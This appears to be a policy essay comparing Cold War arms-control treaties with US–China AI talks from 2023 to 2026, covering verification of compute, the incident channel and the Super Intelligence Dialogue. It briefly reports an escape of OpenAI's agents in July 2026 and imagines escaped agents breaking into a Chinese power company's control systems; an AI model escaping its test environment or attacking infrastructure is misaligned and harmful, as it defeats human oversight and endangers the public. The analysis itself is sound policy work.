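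The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other continue some of their spying. Each could count the other's missile silos by satellite, so neither had to admit inspectors. The Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance* describes the treaty as the first to forbid interfering with the other side's satellites and similar means of checking compliance.

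But satellites couldn't see how many warheads a missile carried, and SALT I didn't limit the number. The text, reproduced in *1972 SALT I* (1972), allowed both countries to modernise their missiles. Both added warheads, so their arsenals grew steeply during the 1970s even though both kept to the agreement.

The Senate never ratified the successor treaty, SALT II, because relations collapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. Yet the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties* reports that both sides formally observed the treaty's main limits until 1986. Each side kept to a treaty that wasn't legally in force through the most hostile years of the later Cold War, probably because it expected to be worse off if the other abandoned the limits too.

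In the ABM Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to leave itself open to missile attack. The reasoning was that a country able to shoot down incoming missiles might think it could strike first and survive the retaliation, so its rival would build more missiles to get through. The treaty allowed each country two defended areas, which a 1974 protocol reduced to one, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The Soviet Union kept its defence of Moscow, and the United States chose a missile field in North Dakota.

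In 1983 the United States revealed that it had detected a large Soviet radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed such radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, and this one was about 800 kilometres from the nearest border, according to a chronology from the Federation of American Scientists. Five years later, American diplomats still had instructions to get Moscow to dismantle it, as recorded in the U.S. Department of State's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*. The Soviet government eventually agreed, and the treaty survived the dispute, although correcting the violation took far longer than detecting it.

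### Helping an enemy avoid accidents

Some cooperation needed no inspections because neither side gained by cheating. During the missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken hours to arrive, so in June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype line, known as the hotline. The channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed on in 2026 loosely follows this precedent. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union also promised to warn each other about nuclear accidents. Two years later Nixon and Brezhnev signed an agreement on research into peaceful uses of atomic energy, which the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* cites in arguing for more cooperation today.

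America even wanted Soviet weapons to be safer. It had developed permissive action links, coded locks that stop anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In December 1962 John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, described the idea in a public lecture, partly so that the Soviets would hear about it. An unauthorised Soviet missile launch would have been a disaster for America too. Rendall and colleagues apply the same reasoning to superintelligence. No country wants its rival to lose control of it, so each has a reason to share what it learns about alignment.

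Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, studied such cases in "Keep your enemies safer" (2024). He argues that a state's ability to help a rival depends on the technology as well as the politics. Scientists can explain the basic idea of a lock in a lecture, but more complex safety systems require them to work closely with the other country's scientists, which takes trust and risks exposing weapon designs. In the 1990s, the United States decided against giving China similar help with its warheads.

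This may limit what countries can share about AI safety. American researchers already publish many alignment methods, and Chinese companies can read them. But helping a rival apply a method to its own best model would reveal a lot about that model. Sharing alignment methods also poses a problem that sharing nuclear locks didn't. While a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful, a method that gets an AI system to do what its makers want also makes the system more useful, including to an army.

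### Smallpox, and the ban that nobody could check

The two countries' greatest joint success was helping to eradicate smallpox. Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet deputy health minister, proposed the goal to the World Health Organization in 1958. The Soviet Union gave more than a billion doses of vaccine, and an American doctor, Donald Henderson, led the intensified campaign from 1966. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

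While Soviet factories were making smallpox vaccine, Soviet military scientists were turning the virus into a weapon. President Nixon ended America's offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned such weapons completely but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed the convention, helped to administer it, and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, a large network of laboratories and factories that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. The Soviet biological weapons programme as a whole employed tens of thousands of people.

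In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but didn't learn the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had violated the Biological Weapons Convention.

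Hostility probably contributed to the Soviet Union's violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, since some of the scientists involved later said they had assumed that America was cheating too. But the Soviet Union was keeping to SALT I in the same years, under the same leaders and with the same ideology. The obvious difference is that America could check compliance with SALT I by counting Soviet silos, but it couldn't see inside a Soviet vaccine plant.

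### What made agreement possible

Historians usually credit the agreements to the fright of the Cuban missile crisis, rough equality between the two arsenals, reconnaissance satellites, contacts between scientists, and a shared fear of accidents. Different factors mattered for different agreements. The crisis clearly hastened the hotline and the test ban, but SALT I came a decade later, when the fright had faded.

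Equality mattered for SALT I because neither side would freeze its forces while far behind. But the Soviet Union signed the test ban in 1963, when America was well ahead in missiles. This is mildly encouraging for AI, where China is far behind in chips, because a weaker country may accept limits on a dangerous activity even if it would refuse a cap on its total strength.

Scientists changed what politicians thought was possible. Joseph Rotblat, who had left the Manhattan Project, helped found the Pugwash conferences in 1957, where scientists from both blocs met privately. At a 1962 meeting, American and Soviet scientists suggested sealed "black boxes" that would record tremors without a resident inspector. The negotiators took up the idea but still failed to agree on a complete test ban. Scientists also spent years explaining to Soviet colleagues why missile defences could be dangerous. When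 American leaders made this argument to Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin in 1967, he was indignant that anyone could object to defence. His government signed the ABM Treaty five years later, though by then it was also worried about an American missile defence programme.

Both countries had several of these advantages in the 1970s, but their ban on biological weapons still did not hold. Some agreements, such as the hotline, didn't need verification, but it mattered a great deal whenever one side could gain from cheating.

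### Reagan and the "evil empire"

Ronald Reagan's record seems to be the best evidence that hostile language does no lasting harm. In March 1983 he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", and later that month he announced research into a missile defence meant to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". But in December 1987 he signed the most intrusive arms agreement the two countries had made.

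Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by June 1991, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. International Information Programs, a former State Department bureau, counts 846 American missiles and 1,846 Soviet ones. Starting in July 1988, American inspectors carried out 452 inspections, the Federation of American Scientists reports. Each side could also keep up to 30 inspectors permanently at one of the other's missile plants, the Americans at Votkinsk in Russia and the Soviets at Magna in Utah. The Soviet Union had previously refused for years to allow more than three inspections a year to check whether suspicious tremors were nuclear tests.

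Reagan's language had softened in the meantime. In November 1983 he wrote in his diary that Soviet leaders were so afraid of an attack that someone ought to reassure them. That month a NATO exercise called Able Archer had alarmed some Soviet officials, though historians disagree about how much. In a conciliatory speech in January 1984, Reagan imagined an ordinary Soviet couple and an ordinary American one sheltering from the rain and finding they had plenty in common.

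The speech didn't produce a treaty. The Soviet Union had walked out of the missile talks when new American missiles reached Europe, and little changed until Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985. In 1981, Reagan had offered to cancel the planned American missiles if Moscow scrapped its own. Soviet leaders rejected the offer, but Gorbachev accepted a version of it in 1987, after dropping his demand that America first limit its missile defence research.

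The largest change was therefore in Moscow. Reagan hadn't stopped criticising the Soviet system either. Six months before signing the treaty, in a speech in Berlin, he challenged Gorbachev to tear down the wall. He did not take back "evil empire" until May 1988, when he told a reporter in Moscow that he had been talking about another era.

But the softer tone came first, so this history can't show that it was unnecessary. Gorbachev might have found it harder to persuade his generals to give up twice as many missiles as the United States if Reagan had still been promising to defeat them. Some of Reagan's admirers think his earlier hostility and military build-up forced the Soviet concessions. Others give more credit to the failing Soviet economy and Gorbachev's own ideas. On either account, the new Soviet leader mattered more than the change in American rhetoric, and Americans today have much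 less control over who leads China than over how they talk about it.

The hostility was dangerous, and the 1987 treaty does not make that risk reasonable in hindsight. In September 1983, weeks after Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles approaching. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm. His superiors were expecting the worst of America that autumn, and an officer who believed the warning could have started a catastrophe.

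### Could anyone check an AI agreement?

Data centres are the closest thing AI has to missile silos. Analysts have used satellite photographs to estimate that Huawei's site at Horinger has capacity equivalent to tens of thousands of Nvidia's H100 chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, suggests that outsiders could find sites as small as 10,000 H100s. It warns that this figure rests on a single analysis and that researchers have paid too little attention to attempts to hide sites. It also leaves open how America and China would each confirm that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

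A photograph shows how large a data centre is but not what it is doing, because the same chips can answer customers' questions one week and train a new model the next. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this problem with inspections under the INF Treaty. The Soviet Union still had a permitted missile that resembled a banned one, so inspectors measured the neutrons from their warheads to tell them apart. No instrument can yet measure how dangerous an AI system is in a way that experts on both sides would accept. Chips that report on their own use might help with the narrower question of how much training a country is doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that such methods are feasible in principle, but some are more mature than others.

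In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. States accepted nuclear inspectors because inspecting a power station reveals little about a country's military. Inspecting a country's AI would expose far more, so they think states would always lose more by revealing secrets than they would gain from restraint. They suggest instead that leading states and companies agree to keep military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example by running it on separate hardware. The superpowers did something similar with rockets, putting nuclear missiles in underground silos and leaving their space rockets on open launch pads, which made the two easy to tell apart.

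Their objection is strongest against limits on how armies use AI. An agreement not to train models above a certain size could be verified with less information, since an inspector could ask how much computing a training run used without reading the model. But better algorithms would let a cheater do more with the same chips, so the limit would have to fall over time. The competition could also move into whatever the agreement didn't count, as happened after SALT I.

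*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a model of a pause between a leader and a follower to show that the problem gets worse over time. The pause can last if monitoring can deter cheating at a cost to each country no greater than its gain from cooperating. But chips keep improving during the pause, so a secret project needs less and less time to catch up with the frozen models. Suppose, as an illustration, that a hidden data centre would need 12 months to catch up at the start, and that the computing power a cheat can hide doubles every year. It would need six months after one year and three after two. If the other country takes four months to notice and respond, the pause stops being safe after about 19 months. In Gan's own simulations, verified safety research by both countries extends the agreement to about month 25, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to about month 32.

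In the model, a follower that relies partly on copying, as Chinese companies do when they distil American AI models, slows down as it catches up. So a leader that pauses stays ahead for longer than the size of its lead suggests.

### Companies, customers and the prize for coming first

Governments ordered and owned the weapons that these treaties limited, whereas private companies own the leading AI models. This difference is less of an obstacle than it looks, because governments can bind companies if they choose. The INF inspectors in Utah watched a privately run factory, and the Trump administration took two of Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026. Vaynman and Volpe think companies might even welcome some rules, because membership could bring government contracts and access to rich markets.

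The civilian value of AI is a harder problem. The test ban covers peaceful nuclear explosions as well as weapons tests, because the negotiators couldn't tell them apart without extra controls. Some engineers had hoped to dig canals with nuclear bombs, but few people regretted giving that up. A ban on all advanced AI would mean giving up far more. The nearest encouraging case is the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which both the United States and the Soviet Union signed. It restricted chemicals that private companies sold for use in refrigerators and spray cans, and even made an exception for Soviet factories already under construction. But those chemicals had possible substitutes, and nobody thought that producing the most of them would make a country dominant.

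That last difference may be the most serious. By the time the superpowers signed their first treaty, each already had the bomb, so neither could win by getting it first. The Baruch Plan was the only proposal that would have stopped one side from acquiring a weapon the other already had, and it failed. The ABM Treaty is a more hopeful example because a perfect missile defence could also have given one country a decisive strategic advantage. But when the treaty was signed in 1972, such defences were expensive and worked badly. When Reagan came to believe in 1983 that they might work, he started a large programme to develop them, and his officials interpreted the treaty more loosely to permit more testing.

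Vaynman and Volpe expect America and China to reach each important stage of AI at nearly the same time, so that coming first would bring little advantage. That would make AI more like missiles in 1972 than the bomb in 1946, which is the closer comparison if Aschenbrenner is right. Leaders act on what they believe they would gain by coming first, so the framing could influence them even if it has no effect on the technology. In the same collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell what AGI could do for its armed forces. He admits that AI companies have strong reasons to oversell it, because grand promises attract investment.

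### Do both sides believe in the danger?

Hiroshima had shown everyone what a nuclear weapon could do, and scientists in any country could measure fallout. But leaders disagree about whether AI is dangerous, and Trump has called the fears a hoax. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) predicted that states would tolerate less burden from checks on AI than from checks on nuclear weapons because AI security was a low priority, but that this could change as the risks became more pressing.

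Like the *Lucky Dragon* accident, the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 may have made a theoretical danger concrete. But the test ban came nine years after that accident, and only after the missile crisis. Amodei and others who expect far more dangerous AI within a year or two don't think there is that much time.

The Cold War record refutes the strongest form of the critics' third link. Governments that loathed each other's political systems made agreements about the most dangerous technology they had, and mostly kept the ones they could check. Americans can therefore condemn one-party rule without making an AI agreement impossible. But the condemnation may still do harm. Suspicion helped reduce a complete test ban to a partial one, and in 1983 it made a false alarm much more dangerous.

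These treaties do not show that an AI agreement would work. Both superpowers kept to limits on missile silos, which satellites could count. Advanced AI looks more like biology, where the same laboratory can make a vaccine or a weapon. The Soviet Union signed a complete ban on biological weapons and violated it for about twenty years.

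## US–China talks on AI from 2023 to 2026

Three years of talks between the United States and China have produced joint statements, a dialogue, and a plan to warn each other about serious incidents, but the two countries have not yet agreed to any limit on AI that would require inspections. The period is useful evidence about framing because US officials changed how they talked about China partway through.

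| Date | Step | What it committed the two governments to |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Studying the risks and meeting again |
| May 2024 | Geneva talks | Nothing |
| November 2024 | Biden–Xi statement in Lima | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| July 2025 | Rival national plans | Nothing towards each other |
| May 2026 | Beijing summit | More talks |
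| September 2026 | Washington summit | A regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents |
| November 2026 | Shenzhen meeting | Human involvement in major military decisions, by the American account |

### Talks under Biden

In October 2023 China published a Global AI Governance Initiative, in which it opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI. This may be the clearest official Chinese objection to the democracy-versus-autocracy framing. But in the same passage China also objected to technological monopolies and disruption of the AI supply chain, so even here its complaint about ideology came with one about chips.

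Two weeks later Britain hosted the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to study the risks and keep meeting. The next day a smaller group of governments, most of them democracies, agreed with leading companies on testing new models before release. China was not part of that agreement.

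Biden and Xi met near San Francisco in November 2023 and agreed that their governments should talk about AI. Officials from both governments met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American chip controls and other restrictions, as a structural realist would expect. They issued no joint statement and set no date for a second meeting.

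The two governments made a little more progress at the United Nations that year, where each supported the other's non-binding resolution on AI. In Lima in November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made that promise in 2022, but China had not. The statement did not require either country to give up any weapons, and outsiders cannot verify compliance. But it was specific, and both governments included it in their accounts of the meeting.

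Throughout this period, Biden publicly described world politics as a contest between democracies and autocracies. According to Chinese accounts of their meetings, he also told Xi that America did not seek to change China's political system, a reassurance close to Colby and Kaplan's. It is hard to say whether Beijing believed the hostile public message or the reassurance Biden gave in person.

### Two plans in one week

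On July 23, 2025, the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which describes a race for global dominance. Three days later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang presented China's Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a new World AI Cooperation Organization. Li warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

The two plans were nearly opposite in tone. China called for a leading role for the UN, common technical standards, risk assessment, and help for poorer countries that lack computing power. The United States called for selling complete packages of American chips, models and software to allies, and for countering Chinese influence in international bodies. Neither government made a commitment in its plan that the other could hold it to.

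China's gentler language is weak evidence of gentler aims, because China can't buy the best chips and so gains from rules that favour sharing. The United States, as the supplier, likewise gains from selling chips to friends and refusing rivals.

### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 was the first by an American president since 2017. Afterwards, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) announced that the two countries should build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" based on fairness and reciprocity. Liu (2026) compared the two governments' accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and found that they meant different things by the phrase. She called this "a mutually useful ambiguity" that let Washington advertise deals and Beijing advertise a doctrine.

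The White House wrote of fairness and reciprocity, while Xinhua, China's state news agency, describes the relationship as one of "respect, fairness and reciprocity". The difference bears directly on the democracy-versus-autocracy framing because respect, in Chinese diplomacy, usually includes accepting the other country's political system. A government worried about regime change would be expected to use the word, but respect also covers Taiwan, so its use doesn't prove that Beijing had that worry.

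Commentators disagreed about how much the summit had changed. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, judged in *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) that strategic competition was the same as before. A more hopeful commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) argued that the meeting had helped move AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks. By July the Chinese foreign ministry was referring to an "important consensus" between the leaders on AI, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026).

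Mistrust continued despite the friendlier tone. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) noted that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. Asia Times (2026) reported that when news of a planned AI dialogue came out in July, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted it because China was gaining the upper hand. They treated an offer to talk as a sign of weakness, which is one way a race framing on either side can make cooperation harder.

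The first session took place in September, just before Xi's visit to Washington. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026) reported that economic officials had discussed a communication channel for AI concerns. China's commerce ministry described the talks as the first AI dialogue held under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The officials negotiating tariffs were now handling a subject that diplomats and security officials had handled in 2024.

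Trump lowered expectations on the morning of the summit. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes his post about AI, in which he wrote "I want to leave it exactly where it is" and added that China wanted the same. Xi, by contrast, says in The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) that the two countries have the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. But Xi did not propose a limit and neither did Trump, so nobody found out whether Xi would have accepted one.

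### The dialogue and the incident channel

The White House published the results late the following night. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, lists three:

- A U.S.–China Super Intelligence Dialogue on risks and benefits, which would next meet by November.
- A "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.
- An agreement to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI.

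The last item is confusing because the Trump administration uses "SI" to mean AI in general, not only systems far beyond human ability. Beijing doesn't seem to have adopted the term. Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman was still offering to continue the "inter-governmental dialogue on AI", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). He also said the UN should remain the main channel for governing AI worldwide.

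The incident channel is the most practical result of the three years of talks. Suppose a swarm of American AI agents escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did in July, and broke into the control systems of a Chinese power company. Chinese officials would see an attack coming from American computers. Through the channel, the US could quickly tell them that it was an accident and how to stop it. As with the Cold War hotline, neither side gains much by refusing to answer.

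But the design is still vague. Berkowitz points out that nobody has said which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements don't specify who would staff the channel or what happens after an alert. Washington can also pass on a warning only after the company running the model has noticed and reported the accident, a problem the hotline didn't have. A warning also reveals something about what the escaped system can do, so both governments have a reason to wait until they are sure.

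Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, gave the fullest account of the dialogue in a speech on November 10. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. He also told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the countries.

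Exchanging test methods would go further than any earlier US–China talks on AI. China was left out of this kind of work at the 2023 Bletchley summit.

### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again for an hour on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", which he considered a major achievement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would extend the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to all weapons.

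Later in the same interview, Bessent described the agreement as covering any "major military operation", which is much narrower than his first version. A drone's choice of target is a military decision, but few people would call it a major operation. A human could also be "involved" by approving a list of a thousand targets without reading it. No one outside an army could check whether a drone had picked its own target or a human had approved it, and Vaynman and Volpe think arms control is least likely to work in this area.

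The Chinese account was less detailed. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, according to the foreign ministry, Xi called for coordination to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, but that the ministry described no specific safety mechanism. The same day, Trump told the summit that America opposed global regulation that could stifle AI. He also told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least "minimum guardrails" but hadn't defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

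It isn't clear whether the Super Intelligence Dialogue held its promised session. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and the governments may count the leaders' conversation as enough. By December 5, neither government appeared to have announced a separate session or published results from one, such as a list of reportable incidents or a shared test.

The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15. Trump says Xi will attend, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026) lists super intelligence among the summit's themes, but AsiaOne expects the two leaders to be busy with tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.

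### How official American language changed

Both US parties once described international competition as a contest between political systems. Trump's 2017 National Security Strategy described a competition between "free and repressive visions of world order" in Asia. In 2020 his secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, said that if the free world didn't change communist China, communist China would change it. Biden's 2022 strategy devoted a passage to competition between democracies and autocracies.

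Trump's second administration mostly dropped the framing of democracy versus autocracy. In January 2025 Trump ordered officials to sustain America's "global AI dominance". The National Security Strategy of December 2025 promised good relations with other countries without imposing democracy on them, and it treated China mainly as an economic competitor. In January 2026 the Pentagon's defence strategy went further and said that America's aims in Asia did not require regime change. The Pentagon's head of policy by then was Elbridge Colby, who had argued in 2020 that Washington should tell Beijing this.

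The change was only partial. In Paris in February 2025, Vance warned about authoritarian AI. The AI Action Plan later directed officials to test Chinese models for CCP talking points, and in September a US government testing centre reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading CCP narratives more often than American models did. But the government's main documents now focus much less on China's political system and much more on American power than those from 2022 did.

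The shift to "dominance" replaced one hostile race framing with another, so it is not evidence of what happens when a government stops using hostile language. A Chinese leader who worries mostly about the party's survival should find the new framing less threatening, but one who worries about China's place in the world might find it more threatening.

### Did the competition ease?

In 2025, after Washington had toned down its talk of democracy, the United States and China had their worst trade fight in decades. Within months of Trump's return, American tariffs on Chinese goods reached 145 per cent, and China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The timing is hard to explain if talk of democracy was a main cause of the hostility.

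Relations improved after Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in South Korea that October. The US then loosened restrictions on chip sales in January 2026. The warmer relationship may also have delayed some new restrictions. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Trump suggested his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have held back controls to avoid a "blow up" with China.

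On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes two main changes. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to data centres abroad that rent out significant computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. They also need one to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers there. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met.

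The rule's timing had a lot to do with events at Nvidia. Jensen Huang had just resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who once led Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), called the rule "long-awaited" and linked it to the affair. The rule may therefore be weak evidence of whether the administration had changed its mind about China. The meeting still went ahead. Bessent said the agreement on military AI had nothing to do with competition, and that American labs still needed to keep their lead.

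Congress wanted tougher controls throughout. The House passed a bill to extend them to remote access, and senators proposed letting Congress review chip licences and forcing allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions. ABC News quotes arguments for these bills based on loopholes and security, but none that mention freedom. However, the House still has a committee named after the Chinese Communist Party, and its members still talk about the party.

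In industry, the ideological language continued and may have grown. Anthropic published its case for democratic leadership in 2026, months after the White House had shifted to talking about dominance, and Amodei repeated in November that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Chinese leaders could still hear the older framing every week from the people building the most powerful models. Nobody seems to have measured how common it remained. A count like CSET's, extended from 2019 to 2026 and split between officials, legislators and companies, would show how much its use really declined.

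### What the two sides can claim

Structural realists can point out that America kept restricting China's access to chips while its rhetoric took three very different forms. They can also explain the warmer tone between the two countries. In 2025 each learned that it could badly hurt the other, America with tariffs and chip controls and China with limits on rare earth exports, which gave both a good reason to be polite.

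Critics of the framing can reply that cooperation on AI advanced once the governments stopped arguing about political systems. The Geneva talks produced no results, while the 2026 talks have already led to a second round of commitments. Hostile governments find it hard to set up an incident channel because each suspects the other will use it to mislead.

 

Washington toned down its ideological language in 2025, but the AI dialogue did not resume until September 2026, about 20 months into Trump's term, so the language can't have been the only obstacle. The Lima statement, still the only commitment on weapons that both governments have clearly put in writing, dates from Biden's presidency.

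The chip controls of 2026 count against the critics if they claim that talk about autocracy in particular drives the competition. The controls are not evidence for or against the broader claim that race framing in general drives it, because American officials never stopped talking about a race. Trump's conduct in September even supports this broader claim. The Straits Times reports that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He declined to go further in talks with China and gave the race as his reason, without mentioning democracy. But he might have declined anyway, since he doubts the danger.

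### What else changed

Several other things happened between the Geneva talks and the Washington summit, and any of them could have produced the dialogue.

The escape of OpenAI's agents gave both governments an obvious reason to want a channel for communicating about incidents, but it probably shaped what the officials discussed rather than starting the talks. According to Asia Times, Reuters reported the planned dialogue on July 21, the same day that OpenAI disclosed the escape. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* had already discussed newly announced channels for dialogue after the May summit.

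AI came up in the trade truce talks, and the same officials handled both AI and trade. Each government may have accepted an AI dialogue partly because it was an easy way to show progress while they argued over tariffs and farm goods.

In May 2024, US and Chinese officials in Geneva discussed dangers that were mostly hypothetical. By 2026, AI agents could break into well-protected networks, so the two governments would have had more to discuss regardless of their rhetoric.

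*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the two leaders hugging and holding hands, and Xi welcoming Trump at the airport, which Xi had never done for a foreign leader. Trump told Xi that "as long as you and I are in charge", the countries would never have a problem. If the AI dialogue depends on this friendship, it could end when either man leaves office, however their successors frame AI.

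Trump's friendship with Xi is hard for both theories to explain. Structural realists say personal warmth shouldn't matter much between great powers. Critics of the framing can say that friendly language also affects relations, and that Xi may pay more attention to how an American president treats him than to any strategy document. But Trump was just as complimentary about Xi for much of his first term, and relations still collapsed in 2020.

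The trade truce expires on January 10, 2027. If it lapses while the leaders remain on good terms and Washington's language stays the same, what happens to the AI dialogue will help show whether the dialogue depended on the tone or on the truce.
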